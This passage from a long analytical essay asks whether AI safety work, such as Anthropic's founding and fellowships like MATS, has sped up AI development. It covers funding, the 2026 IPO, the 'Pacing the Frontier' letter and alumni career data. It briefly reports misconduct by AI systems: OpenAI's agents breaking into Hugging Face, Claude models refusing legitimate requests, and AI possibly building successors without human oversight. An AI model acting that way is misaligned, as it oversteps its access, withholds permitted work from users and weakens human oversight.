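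Anthropic also hoped to change how other companies behave. Amodei calls this a race to the top, in which Anthropic adopts a precaution and its competitors feel pressure to follow. In September 2023 the company promised not to train or release models above certain levels of ability until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI published a similar policy three months later, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. So rivals do imitate each other's policies, but publishing a policy is easier than obeying it, and the argument works only if rivals also copy the expensive precautions. Matuschak, in *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, finds the company's essay unpersuasive partly because it does not discuss why other laboratories would pay attention, and objects that it ignores incentives, since the founders, funders and employees of such a company all stand to gain enormously from going faster.

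The last part of the case is that if careful people stay out, someone less careful will take their place. Altman made this argument about Google in 2015, and Anthropic's supporters now make it about OpenAI. It would be a good argument if the number of leading laboratories were fixed, but OpenAI stayed open after Amodei left, so Anthropic became an additional laboratory. It displaces the others only as far as it wins customers, investors and researchers they would otherwise have had. OpenAI also lost many of the people who might have restrained it from within.

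Anthropic wrote that it must try to keep safety research from speeding up dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying outdated models. If alignment proved impossible, it said, its role would be to gather the evidence and sound the alarm so that the world could prevent the development of dangerous AI.

### What the founders did at OpenAI

Some critics within the safety community say that Anthropic's founders have acted as moderate accelerationists since before the company existed. These critics argue that the founders sped up AI twice, first by making OpenAI's language models much larger and then by founding a competitor.

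In 2019 several of Anthropic's future founders worked out scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a language model improves with more data, computing power and parameters. They published the laws in January 2020. Anthropic says that the same team led the effort to train GPT-3, partly because of these results. According to the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up its model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, so that its lead over less careful competitors would give it time to make the model safe.

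The lead did not provide that time. OpenAI published a paper describing GPT-3 and began selling access to the model in June 2020. Hao reports that DeepMind put more resources into language models because of GPT-3, and that researchers at Google and Meta pressed their managers for more computing power. The managers mostly refused until ChatGPT appeared. The critics take these refusals as proof that nobody else would have spent so much so early. The refusals also show that GPT-3 alone did not start a race among executives.

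The founders' defenders reply that Google and Microsoft were already training large language models, so someone else would probably have built something like GPT-3. They also argue that the safety researchers did not act alone. Ilya Sutskever officially directed the scaling work, and Alec Radford, who built the first GPT, led the team alongside Amodei, who did not control what OpenAI sold.

Christiano, who worked with Amodei at OpenAI, defends the acceleration itself. He argues that if companies had waited, chips would have kept improving, and someone could later have used them all at once to make a sudden and disruptive leap. He guesses that avoiding this did more good than all the extra safety work that slower progress would have allowed. The critics answer that early scaling may have enlarged the stock of hardware available for a later leap, because when OpenAI used more chips, Microsoft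 built more data centres and Nvidia made more chips.

The charge is more convincing about publishing than about scaling. Others might well have built larger models anyway, but researchers who wanted more time for safety had little reason to tell competitors how reliably spending on larger models would pay off. Anthropic later adopted a policy that fits this criticism. It wrote in a 2023 essay that it generally does not publish its capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress".

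Competitive pressure influenced the departure itself. Hao quotes a person who left with Amodei as saying that the group was "on a clock". The scaling laws implied that each generation of models would cost much more than the last, so anyone who wanted to found a competitor had to do it soon.

### Early money and the first Claude

Wealthy people from the safety community provided much of Anthropic's early funding. In May 2021 the company announced a $124 million round led by Jaan Tallinn. His leading role is surprising, given his rule of remaining a small investor. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose fortune financed Open Philanthropy, also invested in that round. In April 2022 Anthropic announced another $580 million in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. About $500 million of that came from FTX, which collapsed that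 November because it had been spending its customers' deposits.

The two rounds came to $704 million. By October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and the public offering then added $81.3 billion. The early money was only about 0.3% of the total, but it was probably the hardest to replace, because FTX invested when technology shares were falling and Anthropic had nothing to sell. After ChatGPT was released, capital was easy to find. Google invested about $300 million in early 2023, and Amazon eventually put in $8 billion. Without Bankman-Fried, Anthropic might have found the money elsewhere or trained its first competitive models perhaps a year later.

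Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but initially kept it for safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude to the public the following March. This is the clearest case of Anthropic giving up an advantage to avoid speeding up AI development, because the boom might have begun several months earlier if the company had released a chatbot in the summer of 2022. But if a false rumour about Anthropic led OpenAI to release ChatGPT sooner, Anthropic's existence as a credible competitor undid some of the benefit of its restraint.

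Anthropic's caution did not last long. In April 2023 TechCrunch obtained a presentation in which Anthropic told investors that it would build a model ten times more capable than the strongest AI at the time, at a cost of $1 billion over 18 months. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which many programmers preferred to OpenAI's models. That October it released a model that could operate a computer by itself, ahead of its main competitors. Many supporters had understood Anthropic to mean that it would stay slightly behind the frontier, and they felt misled. Anthropic had published only a looser statement that it did not wish to speed up capabilities progress and would be "thoughtful" about demonstrating new abilities.

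By late 2026 Anthropic was clearly at the frontier. Its Claude Fable 5.2 competes with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 to be the strongest public model, and one of the company's mathematicians used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion and then reached $11.5 billion in a single quarter. In November, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) put sales at an annual rate of $81 billion.

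The public offering valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares rose on the first day even though American stock indexes were at seven-month lows. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counts 93 pages of risks in the 335-page filing, including the risk that models develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. The offer price was between 18 and 19 times annual sales, a lower multiple than investors had paid in May. Investors seem to have been buying the growth in revenue, and there is no sign that the risk disclosures raised the share price.

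### How another competitor speeds up the race

An additional competitor makes it riskier for a laboratory to delay a release. Suppose a laboratory wants to test a finished model for six months, and each rival has a 10% chance every month of releasing something equally good. The laboratory has a 47% chance of losing its lead before it finishes testing if it has one rival, 72% if it has two, and 85% if it has three. The numbers are invented, but they show that each new rival adds less pressure than the one before. Anthropic joined a field that already included OpenAI, DeepMind, Google's own researchers and Meta, so it probably added less pressure than OpenAI did in 2015, when DeepMind had few serious competitors.

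Competition also pushes laboratories to spend more on computing power to keep their customers and more on pay to keep their researchers. Some of this only moves resources around, since customers who pay Anthropic might otherwise have paid OpenAI. Total spending goes up if the rivalry attracts investment that would otherwise have gone outside AI. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power. Chip makers and data-centre builders expand to meet orders of that size, even if some of the demand would have come from another laboratory.

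ChatGPT is the best evidence that a strong competitor can change its rivals' plans. After OpenAI released it, Google merged its two AI research groups into Google DeepMind and set them to work on Gemini. According to Hao, Chinese companies and investors also started funding very large models in earnest only then. But they were all reacting to a hugely popular product, and Anthropic had none in 2023. Apart from the rumour that hurried ChatGPT's release, there is little direct evidence that Anthropic changed other companies' release dates in its early years.

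In early September 2026, as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to sell shares, OpenAI announced that it would soon release its Astra model widely. Anthropic updated Fable and Mythos in response to complaints about cost, data sharing and refusals of legitimate requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Both companies had reason to hurry. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz considered disappointing by the company's standards and attributed partly to Astra and partly to users' dislike of some recent Claude models. When customers switch this readily, a company that spends three extra months on testing can expect to lose sales within the same quarter.

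Competition can also make a company's refusal ineffective. In early 2026 the US Defense Department stopped using Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over the company's safety limits. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. This episode supports both sides of the argument about Anthropic. A less restrictive company took its place, as Anthropic's founders would have predicted, but Anthropic's restraint changed little about what the government could buy.

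Nobody has measured how much sooner rivals release models because Anthropic exists. Releases have become more frequent since 2023, but companies also have better chips, more money and AI systems that help with research. A good test would compare how long each company spent on safety testing before and after a rival's major release, but this requires the dates on which it finished training its models, which companies rarely publish.

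### Whether safety-minded companies can slow AI down

Anthropic's founders accepted some acceleration in exchange for influence over how AI develops. In 2026 they tried to use that influence to slow the industry. On June 4 Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to raise a similar alarm.

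Critics were suspicious because Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares only days before it proposed a slowdown. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) mentions their long-standing complaint of "doom marketing". Proposing to limit a company's main business is an unusual way to attract shareholders. However, Anthropic supported a slowdown only if its competitors agreed to it and someone enforced the agreement, so it gave up nothing at the time by making the proposal.

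On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies asked Washington, in the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", to help build the means to slow AI down. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the signatory list made that day, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The total later passed 1,290 and included Amodei, Pachocki and Sutskever, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter and writes that it noticeably increased his hope that humanity would survive.

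The letter had more authority than one written by outsiders. Officials who had dismissed the 2023 pause letter as speculation were now hearing from the people who build the systems, and Anthropic's founders had hoped to gain this kind of credibility. But the signatories also said that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", and Anthropic is now one of the main sources of that pressure. It is also one more company that has to agree before a coordinated slowdown can work, although so far it has been among the more willing.

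The appeal has not produced a slowdown. Bessent ruled out a pause in September. The companies were waiting for the government to act, but that same month some of the legislators most sympathetic to them, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws, called on the laboratories to agree on a pacing framework among themselves, in a statement on the New York State Assembly website (2026). One New York legislator, Alex Bores, accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts, according to Axios.

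Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing for its share offering that the company will accept outside evaluators in its offices but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. He adds that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Shareholders are not the main obstacle to slowing down, because the founders keep control through a special class of share and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires it to weigh its stated mission against profit. The founders could choose to slow down, but they have decided that doing so alone would achieve too little.

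#### Delays, resignations and outside evaluators

The companies have delayed some models. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, and it paused some of its work on models. On August 14, a few days after news of the Astra delay, Anthropic said that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that this reversed the companies' usual roles. It also counts against the argument that OpenAI would have been the less careful company in Anthropic's absence. But OpenAI acted only after its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, and it released Astra in early September, less than four weeks after the delay became public.

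Keeping a model from the public slows AI less than it used to. In 2022 Anthropic mainly studied its unreleased Claude. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that it had no plans to sell but that its staff were using heavily for programming, agentic work and generating data. Using a withheld model this way may help a company build the next one sooner. The public avoids the risks of a release, and competitors see less of what is possible, but capabilities progress continues inside the company.

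Some employees have concluded that working inside an AI company does not help. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, writing that both it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and that neither was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, publicly agreed about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. He stayed, however, and thought Anthropic was trying its best. According to Fortune (2026), Sam Marks, another researcher, said that more senior employees were more worried, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. That fear was a reason to found Anthropic, and it now also gives every company a reason to continue, including those that Anthropic's founders considered irresponsible.

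In November the doubts extended to whether to train new models at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely, and some wanted training to stop. Several feared that executives would put profit first. People who talk to reporters anonymously are probably more worried than their average colleague, but both companies acknowledged a problem in their replies. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even at a cost and that, to improve security, it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model.

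Access for outside evaluators is the best recent example of the race to the top. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, with no right to veto their reports. About a month later OpenAI announced agreements for METR and three other organizations to work inside the company. The precaution spread quickly even though it places some burden on companies, but the order of the announcements does not prove that OpenAI copied Anthropic, because OpenAI's may already have been in preparation. Evaluators can say publicly that a company is moving too fast, but they cannot make it stop. Both companies can also remove confidential information from the reports, as Anthropic did in METR's investigation of how fast Anthropic's capabilities were advancing.

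The events of 2026 suggest that safety-minded people inside the laboratories can obtain more testing, more disclosure and delays of a few weeks, but they have not yet slowed the growth of AI's abilities. If governments agree to a slowdown because people like Amodei asked for one, the benefit could be far larger than the acceleration that Anthropic caused. That benefit depends on a political decision that the US government has so far refused to make.

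### xAI, Safe Superintelligence and others

Elon Musk signed the open letter calling for a pause in March 2023 and set up a new AI company, xAI, in the same month. He said that an AI that tried to understand the universe would be safe because it would find humanity interesting. xAI raised $6 billion in May 2024, another $6 billion that December and $20 billion in January 2026, before Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, took it over. SpaceX then raised $75 billion in its public offering in June 2026, though some of that money is for rockets and satellites.

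Musk's fear of AI did not make xAI unusually careful. In July 2025, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized xAI for releasing its Grok 4 model without a report on safety testing. By then, the larger laboratories normally published such reports. The case is some evidence that a founder's worries don't reliably predict how a company will behave. It also shows that one laboratory can ignore a norm set by another.

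Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence the next month with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned to sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence, so that commercial pressure would not rush them. The company raised $1 billion in September 2024 and another $2 billion at a $32 billion valuation in April 2025. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised $2 billion in 2025 for Thinking Machines Lab, which sells products and lists safety among several aims.

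Safe Superintelligence avoids much of the race effect because it takes no customers from its rivals and gives them no new product to match. It can still draw researchers and capital towards superintelligence, and its two funding rounds show that investors will pay billions for a team with no revenue. Those rounds are very small compared with the roughly $222 billion that Anthropic has raised by selling products and promising more. A company that stays out of the market has less money for frontier models and less chance to set an example that competitors must follow. Sutskever also signed "Pacing the Frontier", which suggests that staying out of the market gave him no more power to slow other companies than Amodei gained by competing.

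## Training safety researchers who later build capabilities

Thousands of people have taken courses and fellowships meant to train them as safety researchers, and some of them now work on making AI more capable. If the training brought them into AI or made them better at it, the capabilities they build are partly a side effect of safety work.

These programmes have grown quickly. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full time on safety, according to 80,000 Hours. Two other field-building organizations estimate that about 2,000 people will train as safety research fellows in 2026.

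### From a course to a laboratory

The largest fellowship is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), which some Stanford students started as a part-time project in late 2021. Fellows spend a few months on a research project under an experienced mentor, who may work at a frontier laboratory. The programme had 446 alumni by January 2026, according to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director. For summer 2026, MATS received about 2,200 applications and made about 120 offers.

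Fellows learn to run experiments on language models, and many leave with a publication and a reference from someone the laboratories know. Of the 123 alumni who answered a 2025 survey, 32 credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with giving them professional contacts and 21 with a mentor's reference. Capabilities teams value all of these too. Most respondents were engaged and successful, so the survey is better evidence of how MATS helps people get hired than of how often it does.

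Gabriel Wu's career shows how safety programs can lead to a job at an AI laboratory. As a first-year student at Harvard, he received a copy of *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, and joined a small group that met weekly to discuss them. He then attended a bootcamp on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and through it met safety researchers in California. Later he ran Harvard's AI safety group, worked with the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and was persuaded by several people to join OpenAI. Wu works on alignment there, so field-builders can count him as a success. But much of this training would also have prepared him for a capabilities job, and a laboratory employee can change teams more easily than an outsider can get hired.

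Other people train for safety work and never find a job in it. About 6,000 of BlueDot's students do not work full time on safety, and MATS turns away more than nine in ten applicants. Some of these people have spent months learning machine learning to improve their chances, which may help them get jobs at ordinary AI companies. Surveys of fellowship alumni leave them out. Most probably have little effect on frontier AI, since the frontier laboratories are selective too, but nobody seems to have counted them.

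### Recruits who would have entered AI anyway

The effect of training safety researchers depends on what they would have done otherwise. If a physicist takes a safety course, discovers a talent for training neural networks and joins a capabilities team instead of staying in physics, the course has added one person to capabilities work. A computer science student who was already heading for a capabilities job at Google adds nobody by going there after a fellowship, though the fellowship may have made the student better at the job. If that student chooses safety research because of the fellowship, it has moved one person from capabilities to safety.

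MATS relied on this argument in 2023, when critics accused safety programmes of feeding AI hype and capabilities research. Its typical participant was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates, so MATS believed that most participants would have gone into AI anyway. It also tried to put off people who mainly wanted a career in AI by paying much less than an industry internship, advertising mostly within the safety community, and requiring applicants to know the basic arguments about AI risk and answer difficult questions about them.

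These barriers probably keep out people who care only about money, but they do less to keep out those who care about safety now and change their minds later. MATS also had no data on what its participants would have done without it, and alumni accounts differ. One wrote, "If not for MATS I likely wouldn't have gone into technical research", and was less than 70% sure that this was a good thing. Another had left a job as a machine learning engineer to take part, and thought that staying would have made them a better engineer.

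Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has better evidence that such programmes change careers. In 2023 it surveyed about 330 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including some employees of AI laboratories. It asked them to name the four most important influences on their careers, without giving them a list to choose from. Sixty percent named a programme or organization that Coefficient Giving's field-building team was funding. A quarter named university groups, a fifth named 80,000 Hours, and 12% named effective altruism conferences.

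Coefficient Giving had a stake in the answer, because it was paying for these programmes and the survey was partly a way to evaluate its grants. It also surveyed people who had stayed in the field or seemed promising, so someone who took a safety course in 2019 and now improves models at a start-up was much less likely to be asked. The survey therefore can't show how many people such programmes send into capabilities work. It does show that people remember the programmes as turning points, often years later, and nothing suggests that only those who stayed in safety would remember them that way. Field-builders who take credit for the careers they approve of should also accept some responsibility for careers in capabilities.

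Even when training strongly influences someone's career, it may only make that career start sooner. Kidd thinks that without MATS, many of its fellows would still have applied for grants, moved to a city with other researchers and hoped that a mentor would answer their emails. If he is right, MATS mostly saves time for people who had already chosen safety. Its benefit is then smaller than the number of alumni suggests, but it is also less responsible for the few who later switch to capabilities.

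### How many work on capabilities

In 2024 MATS asked the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023, what they were doing, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on control, which means keeping an AI from doing harm even if it is not aligned. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. One person (1.4%) was working on capabilities.

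MATS originally put the capabilities share at 7%, then corrected it to 1.4%. Two of the five people it had listed as working on capabilities had not completed the programme in the period the survey covered. Two of the other three answered only in September 2024, too late for the rest of the statistics. Including them would make the share 3 out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS considers this misleading because other alumni also answered late and are not in the total. The correction seems reasonable, but because four people can move the figure from 1.4% to 7%, the survey supports only the conclusion that few of those who replied worked on capabilities.

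The roughly 85 alumni who did not reply are a bigger problem, because people who have joined a capabilities team may not want to tell the safety programme that trained them. If one in ten of the 85 had joined such a team, the true share would be about 6%.

MATS later reported a ratio of 8 safety jobs to 1 capabilities job, based on tracking its alumni's careers over time. By that count, 11% of the alumni in either kind of work had capabilities jobs. The 2024 survey implied a ratio of about 56 to 1, or 35 to 1 without the independent researchers.

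Part of the gap probably comes from who is counted. MATS said in 2024 that it was looking up where each of its alumni worked, usually from public information, which catches people who ignore surveys. A count of jobs may also leave out independent researchers, who live on grants and made up more than a third of the survey's safety group. The later figure also covers a longer period, so people had more time to run out of grant money, change teams or change their minds. The size of each effect is unknown, so it is unclear whether alumni have been moving into capabilities work or the survey missed those who were already there.

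*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined the profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes, including 218 from MATS. The author later estimated that about 4.5% of them, or around 30 people, worked at frontier laboratories outside the safety teams. The author extracted the data with AI tools, classified the jobs by personal judgement without a formal definition of safety work, and described the results as rough.

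The 4.5% is hard to compare with either MATS figure. Several of the nine programmes train people for policy or journalism, and their alumni are unlikely to build models. If all 30 people had come from MATS, they would be about 14% of its fellows in the sample, so the estimate is compatible with the ratio of 8 to 1. Some of the jobs it counts outside safety teams may be in security, law or communications, and it leaves out people who build capabilities at start-ups. Some fellows had not yet finished their programmes. The most useful figure would be how many alumni still work on safety one, two or three years later, which the author lists as an open question.

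#### Safety staff at laboratories

All of these counts depend on how one classifies the safety teams at frontier laboratories. In MATS's survey, people on those teams generally chose "alignment/control", and some also chose capabilities. Choosing both was reasonable, since work on a method such as RLHF serves both purposes. Job titles are little help, since a company may use "alignment" for work that mostly improves its products.

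Jobs differ a lot in how much they contribute to safety and to capabilities. A researcher who looks for signs of deception in a finished model does far less to speed up the next model than a researcher who designs that model's training. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work". If that is literally true, the distinction between the two kinds of job has little value, and so does MATS's own ratio. A better survey would ask alumni what they did last month, and ask a colleague whether that work had improved a product.

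### The net-neutral ratio

Field-builders accept that some recruits will end up working on capabilities, and try to work out how many can do so before a programme does more harm than good. The net-neutral ratio is the number of new safety researchers per new capabilities researcher at which a programme's benefits equal its harms.

Suppose the world has 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a ratio of 10 to 1. A programme trains 1,000 people, and half of them go into capabilities. Capabilities then grows by 5% to 10,500 researchers and safety by 50% to 1,500, so the ratio falls to 7 to 1. If the ratio is what matters, the programme neither helps nor harms when ten recruits go into capabilities for every one who goes into safety, because the ratio then stays at 10 to 1.

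The example assumes that nobody in the programme would have worked on AI without it. If the 500 people who joined capabilities would have done so anyway, the programme adds only 500 safety researchers, and the ratio falls to 6.7 to 1. If instead the 500 safety researchers would have worked on safety anyway, the programme adds only to capabilities, and the ratio rises to 10.5 to 1. An outside observer couldn't distinguish these cases, even by surveying the programme's alumni, because the results would be the same.

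It also assumes that more safety researchers can make up for faster progress. This is plausible for work that many people can share, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour, but less plausible for problems that need years of thought no matter how many people work on them, or for laws that take a parliament several sessions to pass.

In 2023 MATS estimated that adding one of its typical scholars to safety work would offset adding five to ten typical capabilities researchers, because most capabilities researchers did work with no bearing on the danger, such as image generation, and because safety, as a younger field, had more easy discoveries left. MATS thought a cohort was very unlikely to produce even one to five capabilities researchers. Someone at MATS has since put the net-neutral ratio closer to 1 to 100, which is much more favourable to the programme, while allowing that 1 to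 10 "isn't crazy". These are guesses by people who run the programme, and the change from 10 to 100 shows how little evidence there is behind them.

With eight alumni in safety for each one in capabilities, and one safety researcher worth five capabilities researchers, the person in capabilities would have to do as much as 40 typical colleagues to cancel out the other eight. If one safety researcher is worth 100 capabilities researchers, as in the later estimate, the figure rises to 800. Some of the safety alumni might have entered the field anyway. If only a quarter of them owe their careers to MATS, but the capabilities researcher would never have worked on AI without it, the figures fall to 10 and 200. Even then, the safety alumni would easily outweigh the person in capabilities if that person is a typical researcher.

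Safety trainees who move into capabilities work may well not be typical capabilities researchers. A programme that accepts about one applicant in twenty and gives each a research mentor produces people whom frontier laboratories want. Those who join one are unlikely to work on the image generators that MATS had in mind. Research ability is very uneven, so a few people can account for much of a field's progress.

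In the example with 500 recruits on each side, suppose that five of the people who join capabilities are each worth 1,000 ordinary researchers. The capabilities side then has the equivalent of 15,495 researchers against 1,500, a ratio of 10.3 to 1, which is slightly worse than before the programme existed. Five such people on the safety side would more than offset this. MATS may have trained some, since one alumnus told it that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, would not exist without the programme. But the result depends on ten people out of 1,000, and a survey that reports only percentages cannot show what those ten are doing.

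Arguments about field-building often turn to the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, because if those companies count as products of field-building, they could have sped up AI more than all its ordinary alumni combined. Defenders reply that anyone who counts the companies must also credit field-building with the whole movement that now works on AI risk, including its influence on governments. They also expect future recruits to speed up AI less, because the industry now attracts so many people and so much money that a few more recruits make little difference. That seems right for typical recruits, but less so for exceptional ones, whom laboratories compete to hire with pay in the millions.

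### Mechanize

In April 2025 Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks and forecasts AI progress, and founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch. The three said they wanted to realize the benefits of full automation "as soon as possible", so any acceleration they cause is intentional.

Mechanize makes environments for reinforcement learning, in which an AI agent attempts a task many times and learns from rewards for success. Some environments imitate an office worker's computer, with email, a browser and a code editor. Besiroglu compared the work to "creating a very boring video game", according to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*. The company began with programming, where a computer can check the answer. Each environment consists of an instruction,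 a working codebase and a grader that checks whether the agent followed the instruction.

Making these environments is close to what Epoch's staff already did, because a benchmark also needs realistic tasks and a reliable way to grade them. A developer can use the same tasks and grading to evaluate a model or, by using the score as a reward, to train it. The founders therefore left with a skill that safety-minded donors had helped pay for.

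*Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) reported that Google was in talks to hire some of Mechanize's staff and license its technology for more than $1.5 billion, three times the start-up's last valuation. The recruits would help evaluate and develop Google's models. On September 12, *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (Sina, 2026), citing Business Insider, reported that Google had completed the deal and that Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile showed him at Google DeepMind since August. In about 16 months, he had moved to a frontier laboratory from an institute with safety funding, where a survey in early 2025 might have counted him as a safety researcher.

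#### Whether Epoch was a safety organization

Many people in the safety community saw Mechanize as a betrayal. Epoch had received money from Open Philanthropy and had asked for donations on the Effective Altruism Forum, where it was still advertising jobs in December 2024. Some donors had presumably expected its work to make AI safer. In February 2023 Epoch was raising money to last until September 2025, and one person asked whether an organization should return unspent money if its views change in the meantime.

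Others replied that Epoch had never promised to be a safety organization, and that its purpose was to find out what was happening in AI, so both sides could use its findings. *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* rely heavily on its data. Mechanize's founders had also openly criticized the usual arguments about AI risk for some time. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, wrote that he had helped start Epoch to get more evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more skeptical of the risks as he learned more. He now supported faster development on balance, though he said his colleagues' views varied.

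The defenders have the better case on the charge of betrayal, since nobody has identified a promise that the three founders broke. But safety funding may still have helped accelerate AI, because Epoch gave the founders several years of paid practice, a reputation and an audience, whatever they thought about risk at the time. Field-builders who want to avoid this could look more closely at what an organization's staff believe, but an institute that hired only people worried about AI would produce less credible forecasts.

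#### How replaceable Mechanize was

Other companies were soon selling similar products. Lazarus (2026) reported in *Andreessen Horowitz backs Deeptune's $43M Series A to build 'training gyms'* that a start-up called Deeptune raised $43 million in March 2026 to build "training gyms" for AI agents. Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest venture capital firms, led the round, which was more than four times the $9.1 million that Mechanize had raised. With so much interest from ordinary investors, somebody else would have supplied the laboratories with training environments if Mechanize had not.

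Deeptune raised this money almost a year after Mechanize announced its plans, so the funding is not fully independent evidence. The price Google discussed also suggests that it did not consider Mechanize's staff easy to replace. But Google was trying to catch up in AI programming, and a company in that position may pay a great deal to save a few months. If the deal only helps Google match its competitors' models, it intensifies the race more than it advances the frontier. It could still speed up research, because the laboratories now use AI to write most of their code.

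Mechanize shows why the percentages in the alumni surveys are a poor guide to harm. Its three founders would be less than half a percent of the 647 fellows in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, but they probably did more for capabilities than most of the 30 people it found in laboratories. However, the founders did not come out of a fellowship, and fear of AI was never their reason for working on it. The case is therefore better evidence about what safety donors fund than about people who lose their convictions.

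### Recommending jobs at laboratories

Some people move from safety programmes to AI companies because safety organizations recommend it. 80,000 Hours runs a job board for people who want to work on pressing problems that has listed vacancies at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for years. In 2023, its *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* described such jobs as among the best ways to gain skills and contacts specific to AI, but warned that some could do substantial harm.

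In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the laboratories, argues that techniques for inspecting and aligning models help companies turn them into products, that managers can move safety staff to other work, and that a visible safety team helps a company recruit idealistic people to build capabilities. If the last point is right, a safety researcher can speed up AI just by making the employer look respectable.

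Ellen also found that the board listed jobs with no obvious connection to safety, including prompt engineer, product research engineer and IT support. The board described its vacancies as "handpicked", and Ellen thought that many visitors would apply without reading the organization's longer articles on the risks. After Ellen pointed out one job, on a human data team at Anthropic or another laboratory, 80,000 Hours removed it because it looked more focused on capabilities than the original advertisement had.

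In reply, a member of 80,000 Hours' staff said the organization listed laboratory roles outside safety because it thought they could be the best step for some readers. One commenter went further and argued that taking a capabilities job is probably good for the world. In the commenter's view, whoever took the job instead would do the work about as well but worry less about the danger, and colleagues find it harder to dismiss a worried engineer than a worried member of the safety team.

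"Pacing the Frontier", the employees' letter of July 2026, has since given some support to the second half of that argument. But the argument holds only if people stay concerned for years while their salary, shares and friendships depend on the company, and there is no data on how many do. It also depends on these people being replaceable, but exceptional engineers are hard to replace, and they are the people a safety programme would most like to place in influential jobs.

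#### The OpenAI vacancies

The dispute resumed in July 2024, after a series of departures from OpenAI's safety teams. In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, Raemon (2024) argued that the company had been manipulative and reckless and had failed to prioritize meaningful safety work. Raemon also thought that the board should not list Anthropic's vacancies, but found that case less clear.

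Conor Barnes, who manages the board, answered that listing a job did not mean endorsing the employer. After the news about OpenAI, the board had limited its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, a small part of what the company advertised. Barnes defended the security jobs even assuming OpenAI was reckless, because things would be worse if its models leaked to competitors.

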